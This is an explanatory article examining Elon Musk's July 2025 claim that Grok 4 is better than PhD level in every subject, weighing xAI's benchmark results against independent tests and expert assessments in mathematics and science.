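# Elon Musk's claim that Grok 4 is better than PhD level in every subject

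## What Musk said and what "PhD level" could mean

Grok 4 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released it on 9 July 2025 with a livestream on X, the social network that xAI also owned. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic material on X. Musk told viewers of the livestream that "with respect to academic questions" Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Gizmodo reported that July that xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI.

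"PhD level" has no standard definition, and Musk's wording shifted as he spoke. Test scores can support or weaken his claim only once it is clear what is being compared with what.

### How Grok 4 works

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it generates intermediate steps in which it can work through a problem, correct mistakes and try other approaches. xAI developed this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checking procedure marks the result right or wrong, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful reasoning more likely. According to xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran this training on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and used more than ten times the computing power of earlier runs. It also expanded its checkable problems from mostly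 mathematics and code to "many more domains". Much of Grok 4's practice was therefore on questions with definite answers, like those on most exams.

The model can also use tools to run code or search the web while it works. xAI's researchers had only asked Grok 3, the previous model, to use tools, but they made tool use part of Grok 4's training. A more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. Musk likened it to a study group. He said the copies do not simply vote, because often only one of them finds the trick that solves a problem, and it then shares the trick with the others. Engadget reported that the subscription costs $300 a month.

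Companies compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The benchmark under discussion when Musk made the claim was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists. Each question has a single answer that a grader can mark.

### The wording

Musk reached the claim in stages, three of which Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reported in order. He first called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", a few minutes later "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that "better than Ph.D. level". Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) has the audio and a transcript, apparently produced by speech-recognition software (the model appears as "Grock"). They confirm the order, though the last two statements are part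 of one continuous passage.

Just before the line about graduate students, Musk said that Grok 4 would get a perfect SAT score every time, even on questions it had never seen, and near-perfect results on the GRE in "every discipline of education". Students take the SAT to apply to American universities and the GRE to apply to graduate programmes, and the GRE has separate subject papers in only a handful of fields. A perfect score on either would place the model among the strongest applicants to a doctoral programme, but it would not show that the model is better than people who have finished one.

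Musk went from "PhD level" to "better" while discussing HLE. He guessed that the best any human could score on it was "maybe five percent optimistically", but cited no measurement. He said that a person might be brilliant at linguistics or chemistry, but that no human is at postgraduate level in everything and Grok 4 was. He added that "most PhDs would fail". India Weekly's *Grok 4 is Better Than PhD Level in Everything* quotes him as saying that most PhDs would fail "where Grok 4 would pass", but that last phrase is not in the transcript.

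In context, Musk meant that the PhDs would fail an exam covering all subjects at once. This compares breadth of knowledge, where a model trained on text from many fields has an obvious advantage. A chemist with a doctorate has no reason to know how to distinguish open from closed syllables in a Hebrew text, which was one of the HLE questions that xAI's researchers showed. "Better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions" is a far stronger claim. Its natural reading is that Grok 4 is better than the chemist at chemistry and better than the Hebraist at Hebrew. Musk moved from one comparison to the other within a few sentences, but the argument he gave supports only the comparison of breadth.

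Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model, *Grok 4 Various Things* (2025), reproduces a related post on X in which Musk wrote that Grok 4 "essentially never gets math/physics exam questions wrong, unless they are skillfully adversarial". He added that it could find an error or ambiguity in a question and answer each possible version. In a separate post of 10 July, which The Dallas Express embedded in its coverage, he wrote that Grok 4 was the first AI in his experience to solve "difficult, real-world engineering questions" whose answers were not on the internet or in books. Social Media Today ran the two posts together as one quotation, which obscures the difference between a claim about exams and one about engineering practice.

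### Musk's limits and predictions

Musk qualified the claim as he made it, saying twice that he meant academic questions. PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) quotes him as then conceding that "at times, it may lack common sense" and that Grok 4 had "not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", though he said this was "just a matter of time".

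Later in the livestream he called the model's use of tools "fairly primitive". He compared it with the engineering software at Tesla and SpaceX, where, he said, crash simulations are so accurate that when a physical test doesn't match the simulation, engineers assume the test article is faulty. Musk was talking about the tools that Grok 4 could use, though TRT World's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4* reported the word "primitive" as a dismissal of current AI in general. He also said the model's biggest weakness was its poor understanding of images, and called the model "partially blind". That seems at odds with "no exceptions", since much of anatomy, organic chemistry and art history depends on looking at something.

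Musk said Grok 4 might discover new technologies by the end of 2025, and that he would be "shocked" if it had not done so in 2026. He said new physics might come in 2026 and would "almost certainly" come within two years, by July 2027. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, noted that Musk's timelines often slip, citing self-driving cars and Mars colonies. Musk expected written tests to lose their meaning as models came to answer everything on them, leaving real-world results, such as whether a rocket flies or a medicine works, as the only test.

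### Three readings of the claim

Others had described AI as "PhD level" before Musk did. According to Fortune (2025), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted in June 2024 that the company's AI would reach "PhD-level intelligence". The Decoder later relayed a report that OpenAI planned to sell "Ph.D.-level" research assistants at $20,000 a month. Murati was describing intelligence, the sales plan described a job, and Musk was talking about answering questions, so the label can refer to at least three different abilities.

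One possible meaning is that, in each field, the model answers exam questions better than people with a doctorate in that field. To test this, an examiner would give both the same unseen questions, with stated time limits and rules on using reference works. The people's score is called a human baseline. Without it, a record score shows only that one model has beaten other models. The benchmark's answer key must also be correct. Because Musk said "no exceptions", his claim is false if doctorate-holders reliably outscore the model in even one field, so an average over many subjects is the wrong measure.

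Another is a specialist's working knowledge. Someone with years in a field knows which methods tend to fail, which published results to distrust and when a question rests on a mistake, and little of this fits into a question with one markable answer. Open-ended problems would test it better, with specialists grading the reasoning without knowing whether a colleague or a model had produced it. The physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer tried an informal version, which Mowshowitz reports. Handmer put three problems to Grok 4 in which the chain of reasoning mattered more than the answer:

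- What is the most powerful nuclear reactor that a single Starship rocket could deliver to Mars?
- Why are grains of lunar dust typically about 90 micrometres wide?
- Does decarbonisation still need a much larger electricity grid if batteries get about 10% cheaper every year?

Handmer found it believable that Grok 4 was routinely solving Physics Olympiad problems, but thought it still lacked "the core of insight" that physics requires. Its answers were poor and only slightly better than those of rival models. The one good answer, on the reactor, came from Handmer's own blog, which the model credited. The test had only three questions and one grader, who knew which model had answered, so it proves little. No human specialist took the same test. It does show how a model could do very well in exams and still disappoint an expert. Handmer also agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such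 models are better than an intern on the first day but usually worse than one on the fifth, because they do not build up experience of the work.

Musk's post about engineering questions is weak evidence because he didn't describe any question or answer. Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries* pointed out, about a similar remark he made on materials science, that scientists may already know the answer to a question Musk can't answer.

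The most demanding ability is research, which means producing new knowledge. Universities award the doctorate for a dissertation that makes an original contribution. Evidence of this ability would be a new result that specialists have checked and accepted, with a record of how much of it came from the model, or an invention that works. Musk said in July 2025 that Grok 4 had discovered nothing yet, so by his own account it had not shown this ability. Some admirers were more hopeful. According to Gizmodo, Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, said on a podcast that he had been exploring quantum physics with chatbots and thought Grok 4 could be the place "where breakthroughs are actually happening", but he had not managed to use it. When asked whether such models could produce a novel theory, he said that they could not come up with the new idea and had to be pulled away from conventional wisdom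 "like pulling a donkey".

With its qualifications, Musk's sentence is a claim about exam performance in each field. The engineering post comes closer to a claim about working knowledge, and Musk mentions research only as a forecast.

### Reactions and retellings

Critics objected to the "PhD level" label. Ars Technica's report on the launch called earlier claims about "PhD-level" AI "generally specious marketing talk". Spencer Greenhalgh quoted that passage on a personal blog and argued that a PhD demonstrates, or ought to demonstrate, "a commitment to the process of knowledge production" rather than how much someone knows. *Can an AI agent really do PhD level research*, a blog post about OpenAI's $20,000 agents, argues that a human researcher may object that a project should not go ahead at all, whereas the AI on sale is "compliant, not critical".

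Greenhalgh's argument undermines the phrase "PhD level" more than Musk's claim about Grok 4's ability. If a doctorate certifies the ability to produce knowledge, no exam score can show that a model is at PhD level, and Musk chose the wrong measure. Grok 4 could still have outscored doctorate-holders on questions in their own fields. Greenhalgh added that language models cannot truly compete with people at producing knowledge, but that is a separate, empirical claim, and the definition of a doctorate does not depend on it.

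Others largely accepted Musk's claim. steve.blog's *Grok 4 and the Exponential Approach to Human Intelligence* (2025) kept the restriction to academic tests and softened the comparison to "almost all PhDs in all fields". The Limitless Podcast described the model as "crushing PhDs across disciplines". The Dallas Express put 16 questions to Grok 4 and ChatGPT and concluded that Musk "may have a case". Its questions included the liar's paradox, the composition of the pigment Egyptian blue and the number of times Sherlock Holmes met Albert Einstein. A schoolchild could answer some of them, and the newspaper compared Grok 4 only with another chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how it compares with PhDs.

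Media reports soon dropped Musk's qualifications. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* described Grok 4 as "better than PhD level at everything", omitting his restriction to academic questions. On 12 July, TheBlaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) summarised a broadcast in which the American commentator Glenn Beck said the model had already proved itself superior to PhD-level scholars in all fields by scoring "100% on any test for any field". This claim probably came from Musk's remark about perfect SAT scores. However, xAI had reported a score of about 40% on HLE during the livestream, and TheBlaze's article also gives a score of 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Musk had also said that Grok 4 might discover new physics, which Beck turned into a prediction that it would "uncover new physical laws" and rewrite our understanding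 of the universe by 2027.

Four days later, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, submitted the article for the record at a hearing on criminal uses of AI before the House subcommittee on crime, which he chaired. Members can place such material in the hearing record without anyone checking it. The House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), the printed record of the hearing, shows that Biggs also repeated the claim near the end. He told the witnesses that Grok 4 "already has beyond a Ph.D." and said he thought artificial superintelligence might arrive before 2030. He then asked how long it would be before an algorithm, with no human involved, decided whether the police had probable cause for a warrant. Andrew Bowne, who teaches AI law at George Washington University, replied that superintelligence was "still theoretical and not a foregone conclusion".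 None of the four witnesses responded to Biggs's claim about Grok 4.

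## The test scores xAI offered as evidence

xAI backed Musk's claim with a set of benchmark results. Humanity's Last Exam got most of the attention, but the result that best supports him came from GPQA Diamond, a smaller science test that people with doctorates have also taken. xAI also reported scores on three American mathematics competitions and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

### How HLE works

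The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released HLE in early 2025. By then, leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

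Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they first screened questions using the AI models of the day. They tried every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tried those without images on two more OpenAI models as well. They rejected a short-answer question if any model got it right. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

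Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked these questions in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers per question suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers decided which questions to accept. After a public search for errors, the makers settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025. They also kept a private set to check whether models had just memorised the public questions.

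Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%, with 9% in other subjects. About 14% of the questions require looking at an image, and 24% are multiple choice. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

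Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, write that high accuracy on it would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions", but would not alone suggest that a model could do research by itself. They do not say what score would count as high. So even by their account, HLE tests for "PhD level" only in the exam sense.

### Grok 4's scores on HLE

xAI tested Grok 4 in several settings. The table sets its scores beside those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, the main rivals at the time.

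| Model | Tools | Questions | Score | Correct answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | All 2,500 | 21% | 525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | All 2,500 | 21.6% | 540 |
| Grok 4 | No | All 2,500 | 25.4% | 635 |
| o3 | Yes | All 2,500 | 24.9% | 620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | All 2,500 | 26.9% | 670 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | All 2,500 | 38.6% | 965 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | All 2,500 | 44.4% | 1,110 |
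| Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | About 2,150 without images | 50.7% | 1,090 |

The size of Grok 4's lead depends on which rows one compares. Without tools, it answered about 95 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That lead is real but modest, given a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points on Gemini's score. Grok 4 Heavy with tools answered 570 more than Gemini without them, but 475 of those came from giving Grok web access, code and extra copies of itself. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) more fairly compares Heavy's 44.4% with the second-place score of 26.9%, though this still compares several copies of one model with a single copy of another.

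xAI blurred the settings itself. Its announcement calls Heavy the first model to score 50% on HLE, and only further down attaches the figure to the text-only subset. Leaving out the image questions raised the percentage without raising the number of correct answers. If the two Heavy scores come from comparable runs, the model got only about 20 of the roughly 350 image questions right, which fits Musk's description of it as "partially blind".

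Later tables left out test settings. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Heavy's 44.4% as a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning and doesn't mention tools, so a reader would take it for a score achieved without them. Zoom started a separate ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, partly because others so often mixed full-set and text-only results.

Grok 4 was not on Scale AI's official leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* at launch. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 had the top score there, 25.3%, and no other score was close to the 25.4% that xAI had reported for Grok 4. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that Grok 4 had an entry at 24.5% by January 2026. The difference from xAI's figure is about 22 questions, which is within the margin of error, so the entry supports the unaided score xAI reported.

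However, the official leaderboard leaves out tool use, and the higher scores rest on xAI's own testing. Those scores could also be inflated, because HLE's questions and answers are public and a model that can search the web might find them. HLE's makers had removed questions that earlier models with search could easily look up, but xAI had trained Grok 4 specifically to search. xAI's announcement does not describe any step to keep the model away from pages containing the answers.

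xAI's announcement gives no scores by subject, and the overall figure cannot stand in for them. HLE has about 1,025 mathematics questions, so Grok 4 could in principle have earned all of its 635 correct answers in mathematics. Even Heavy's 1,110 would require only 85 from everything else. Nobody supposes that the answers fell that way, but the total does not rule out a very poor showing in, say, classics or engineering. With more than a hundred subjects in the exam, many have too few questions for a reliable score anyway.

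### The missing human baseline

Phan and colleagues do not report a human score that could support Musk's guess of 5%. The closest they came was having students from top American universities work through two samples of 200 questions in full. They did this to find faulty questions, and they published a rate of disagreement with the answer key.

Five per cent also looks too low. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options each, so a person who guessed at all of them and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 4.8%. A mathematician who could solve one in eight of the mathematics questions would reach 5% without attempting another subject. The only human result in the text of xAI's announcement comes from Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending-machine business and doesn't test an academic subject. Grok 4 finished with $4,694 on average and people with $844.

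HLE includes only questions that existing models got wrong, which makes its scores very hard to interpret without a human baseline. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 questions right on a chemistry exam, and a chemist 70. If the 90 questions the model got right were removed, it would score zero on the remaining ten, while the chemist might know five of them and score 50%, despite having done worse on the full exam. Grok 4 was not among the models used to filter the questions, but it probably shares some of their weaknesses, so the filter may well have lowered its score too.

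The test can also be biased against people. Contributors competing for prizes had a reason to write about obscure details that most biologists have never needed to know, such as the number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail. An ordinary biologist might therefore do worse than Grok 4 on HLE's biology questions. A score of 25%, or even 44%, neither proves nor refutes Musk's claim, because a model with that score could be better or worse than most PhD holders in their own fields.

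Riemer and Peter object to such comparisons altogether. They argue that an exam predicts what a person can do because people who pass have usually learned what the job requires, whereas a model's score measures only its performance on the exam. This is a good reason not to infer working knowledge from HLE, but a weaker objection to a claim about exams. They also say that AI companies are "cramming for the exam". The private questions could help test that, but Scale Labs reports no scores on them on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

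### Errors in the answer key

HLE's answer key is wrong, or at least disputed, on a substantial share of questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of specialists. For 29% of them (±3.7 points), it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the official answer. One of several examples in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, predictions suggest that it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave as a noble gas.

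The review process made such mistakes likely. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the test, says reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key. Nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that got through.

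The makers checked the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed and that confirmed the official answer. The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. The lower figures are probably nearer the true error rate because they allow for a reply from the question's author, though the makers were judging their own test.

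A model that always gave the true answer would lose a mark wherever the answer key was wrong. It could score at most about 71% on chemistry and biology by FutureHouse's figure, or 82% by the exam makers'. On the full exam, a 15.4% error rate would limit it to about 85%, or about 2,115 questions. Even if every disputed question were removed and Grok 4 kept all its correct answers, its score would rise only from 25.4% to 30%, and Grok 4 Heavy's from 44.4% to about 52%.

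Newer models have scored much higher. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%. The following month, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, more than twice Grok 4's. The exam's makers have also published HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%.

### GPQA Diamond

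Unlike HLE, GPQA Diamond has a score from people with doctoral training answering questions in their own fields. Rein and colleagues selected its 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from a larger collection they published in 2023 as *GPQA*. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, or about 173 correct answers. *Grok 4 tops Artificial Analysis intelligence index*, from The Pulse by 42neurons, gives 88.9% for Grok 4 Heavy, or 176. The three-question difference is too small to be meaningful.

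Rein's team tested people who had a doctorate in the relevant field or were working towards one. They got 65% right, or 74% after the team discounted mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The 65% and 34% figures are for the larger collection of questions, although Artificial Analysis reports them as scores on the Diamond questions. The experts scored about 81% on Diamond, but that figure is inflated because Rein's team chose those questions partly because the experts had answered them correctly. In 2024 OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with doctorates, who scored about 70% on Diamond.

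Grok 4 beat all of these baselines. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and found Grok 4 ahead of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro. This is the strongest evidence for Musk's claim because the test compares the model with specialists on specialist questions. But OpenAI had already reported in 2024 that o1 outscored its experts on the test.

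The result covers only biology, physics and chemistry, so it has no bearing on history, law, engineering or mathematics. A single total also doesn't show whether Grok 4 beat the experts in each of the three sciences. The multiple-choice format helps anyone who can rule out bad options but couldn't produce the answer. GPQA Diamond supports a narrower claim than Musk's, that Grok 4 was better than typical PhD-level scientists at hard multiple-choice questions in these three sciences taken together.

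By late 2026 the test had largely served its purpose. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis kept it when removing three other tests from its overall index. But the version of the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* in October 2026 no longer includes it, and uses HLE-Diamond in place of the original HLE.

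### The mathematics competitions

xAI's other academic results came from competitions for American secondary-school students. The AIME and HMMT ask for short answers, while the USAMO, the hardest of the three, requires full proofs. Grok 4 Heavy scored 100% on the 2025 AIME and 61.9% on the 2025 USAMO.

xAI's higher scores on the AIME and HMMT came from letting Grok 4 write and run Python code, which contestants cannot do. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but did not control, calls this setting inappropriate because the organisers design the problems to be solved by hand. TBPN Digest took the perfect AIME score as a sign of contamination, meaning that the problems or their answers had got into the training data, but the use of code is a simpler explanation. The last problem on the 2025 AIME asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 3⁶ have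 cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. A short program can count them. In the tests that Epoch AI consulted, no model, including Grok 4, had solved the problem without code, which is evidence against Grok 4 having memorised the exam.

Those tests, run by the independent groups Epoch AI and MathArena, are a better measure of Grok 4's unaided ability. It was narrowly the best model at this kind of problem, scoring 88% across the AIME, HMMT and a set of practice papers, against 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

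Epoch AI objected that xAI had marked its own model's USAMO proofs without publishing its marking method. The competition has six problems worth seven points each, so a score of 61.9% is 26 points out of 42. xAI told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved three problems, which would earn 21 points, and sometimes received five or six points on each of the two hardest. About five of the 26 points therefore depend on how generously xAI marked incomplete proofs.

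Epoch AI's reviewer found mistakes in xAI's best-rated attempts at both of those problems. One used a step that works only for a finite number of points, but the problem has infinitely many. The other proved that cupcakes could be shared out in fractions, but the problem required whole ones, and the reviewer would have given it a lower mark. With no credit for either problem, the score would be 50%. Epoch AI still thought the result was impressive, because the only other system to have solved the third problem was an unreleased one from Google. It also pointed out that no AI company met the standard of blind marking by outsiders.

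Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence of doctoral-level mathematics, because the people who take them usually haven't started university. The tests are also no longer much use for comparing models. In 2025, Epoch AI considered the short-answer competitions nearly exhausted, with only four of 105 problems left that no model had solved. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the 2025 AIME as a legacy test.

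### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 score has the strongest outside confirmation of any result in xAI's announcement, but it is the least relevant to Musk's claim. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the score. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no academic knowledge, so the score does not measure a model's ability in chemistry or any other academic subject. The result was good evidence that Grok 4 led its rivals at unfamiliar reasoning problems in July 2025, but the lead did not last. In the foundation's 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning entry reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

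## What outside testers found

Independent testers found that Grok 4 was among the best models available in July 2025, and the best on some measures. xAI gave early access to Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. According to OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*, the model scored 73, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70, DeepSeek R1 at 68 and Claude 4 Opus at 64. xAI had never led the index before.

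Grok 4's three-point lead was small and temporary, and the index has no human baseline. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a successor, Grok 4.5, fourth with a score of 54. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index by then, so that score is not comparable with Grok 4's 73.

The most detailed outside study covers only mathematics. xAI paid Epoch AI to carry it out, and Epoch AI had full editorial control. The study combined benchmark results with problems that its reviewer had collected on a personal blog. Epoch AI also hired two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to try the model.

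### How Grok 4 solves problems

Grok 4 tends to use long calculations where a person would look for a shortcut. One problem from the 2025 AIME, for example, rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise around the origin. It asks where the original curve and the rotated one cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 and its rivals reliably solve it like this:

1. Apply the rotation formula, which turns the parabola into x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0.
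2. Substitute y = x² − 4, which gives 3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.
3. Solve this fourth-degree equation.

A person can use symmetry instead. The parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Reflection doesn't move points on that line, so the two curves meet wherever the original parabola crosses it. That leaves only the equation x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve, and the curves cross at x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31, and y ≈ −2.27.

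Grok 4 was the first model in MathArena's tests to solve a problem from the HMMT math competition about a line through two random points in a hexagon. The official solution builds up neatly from triangles and rectangles, while Grok 4 set up a quadruple integral that a contestant would probably not have had time to finish. Both methods are correct and would earn the same mark on an exam that asks only for the answer. Epoch AI attributed Grok 4's small lead on such competitions to longer calculations with fewer slips. It called the progress "more incremental than revolutionary" in a short summary, *Grok 4’s Math Capabilities*.

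### Reliability on exam questions

Musk had posted that Grok 4 "essentially never" got mathematics or physics exam questions wrong unless they were "skillfully adversarial". Epoch AI's reviewer repeatedly asked the model several questions through its API, the interface for software developers.

| Question | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| How many trucks does it take to carry 80 flagstones in one trip? | 10 of 10 |
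| What shape do two particular tetrahedra make when glued together? | 6 of 10 |
| A simple word problem involving dozens | 6 of 10 |
| How many triples of cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷? (2025 AIME) | 2 of 100 |
| How many attempts does a snail need to cross a grid of hidden monsters? (2024 International Mathematical Olympiad) | 0 of 10 |

In the flagstone question, trucks that can each carry 2,000 pounds must move 80 stones weighing 75 pounds each. The answer is four trucks, because each can hold only 26 whole stones and three would leave two stones behind. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives the wrong answer of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right three times in ten and o4-mini never did. Grok 4's perfect score is impressive, but it failed about half the time when the reviewer used the web app, and Epoch AI could not explain why.

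The question about dozens has no such trick. In one attempt, Grok 4 correctly stated what a dozen is and then got it wrong on the next line. It therefore did better on the trick question than on the plain one, the opposite of what Musk's post would lead readers to expect.

In the snail problem, the grid has 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. The snail goes back to the start whenever it meets a monster, but it remembers where the monster was. Three attempts are always enough to reach the last row. Grok 4 gave that number several times, but its strategy fails if two monsters are diagonally next to each other. A benchmark that marked only the final answer would have counted those solutions as correct.

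Epoch AI chose some of these questions because models tend to get them wrong, so the table does not show how often Grok 4 fails on a normal exam. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides better figures. Grok 4 had four attempts at every problem in four 2025 competitions, without code. It scored 90.8% on the AIME, 92.5% on the HMMT, 95% on a competition run by Brown University and 83.1% on one run by Carnegie Mellon. All four competitions took place before Grok 4's release, so it may have seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised its scores. Even so, it got about one answer in eleven wrong on the AIME and one in six on the Carnegie Mellon competition, so "essentially never" is wrong for mathematics.

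Grok 4 still beat the top 1% of participating school students, who scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on the HMMT.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is closer to doctoral work. It is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems, which models are unlikely to have seen. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

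Grok 4 scored 14% and 12% in two runs of Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the models that Epoch AI had run itself, only o4-mini had done better. Grok 4 also solved six problems that no model had solved in Epoch AI's earlier runs. It solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, one that other models had already solved.

These scores are probably too low. Epoch AI stopped each attempt after 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and newer models were reaching that limit more often. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* also describes a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of Grok 4's correct answers came from the other 58%, it solved between 21% and 24% of those problems.

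Even the corrected estimate is low for a model that Musk calls better than PhD level. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take days. These times are not a measured human baseline, and a number theorist might fail most of the geometry problems. But they imply that specialists can solve problems in their own branch given enough time, while Grok 4 failed at least three-quarters of the full set.

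Later models solve nearly all of the problems in FrontierMath. The revision raised every model's score without changing the rankings much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### What the mathematicians thought

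Panova and Naskręcki tested something closer to a specialist's working knowledge. Both were most impressed by how well Grok 4 searched the mathematical literature. Naskręcki said it "excels at web searches and source comparison" and might become his first choice for exploring a field. He asked it how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, an advanced topic in algebraic geometry, and thought the answer would be a great starting point for a new researcher. On a problem related to Panova's research, Grok 4 found formulas "which even experts might not know about", but miscalculated the final answer.

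They were much less impressed by its proofs. Panova found it especially weak in algebraic combinatorics, her specialty, where its proofs did not seem to have the level of detail a working mathematician needs. She described its style as "mastering handwaving and proofs by intimidation". Naskręcki found its reasoning "full of gaps" even when he pressed it to justify a result. He warned that a convincing but incorrect proof can seriously sidetrack a researcher. Overall, they considered Grok 4 about as good at proofs as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but not good enough for research.

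There were only two testers, they knew which model they were using, and they did not try Grok 4 Heavy. But they judged the model in their own fields, which very few of the tests did. If a combinatorics specialist finds a model's combinatorics inadequate, that counts directly against "every subject, no exceptions", provided "PhD level" includes writing a proof that colleagues would accept.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

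MathArena, a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested proof-writing under stricter conditions, using the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The 2025 contest took place after Grok 4's release, so the model could not have trained on the problems.

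For each problem, Balunovic and colleagues had the model write 32 answers. The model then compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and kept the winner. The researchers repeated this process four times, and two judges marked each winning answer without knowing which model had written it.

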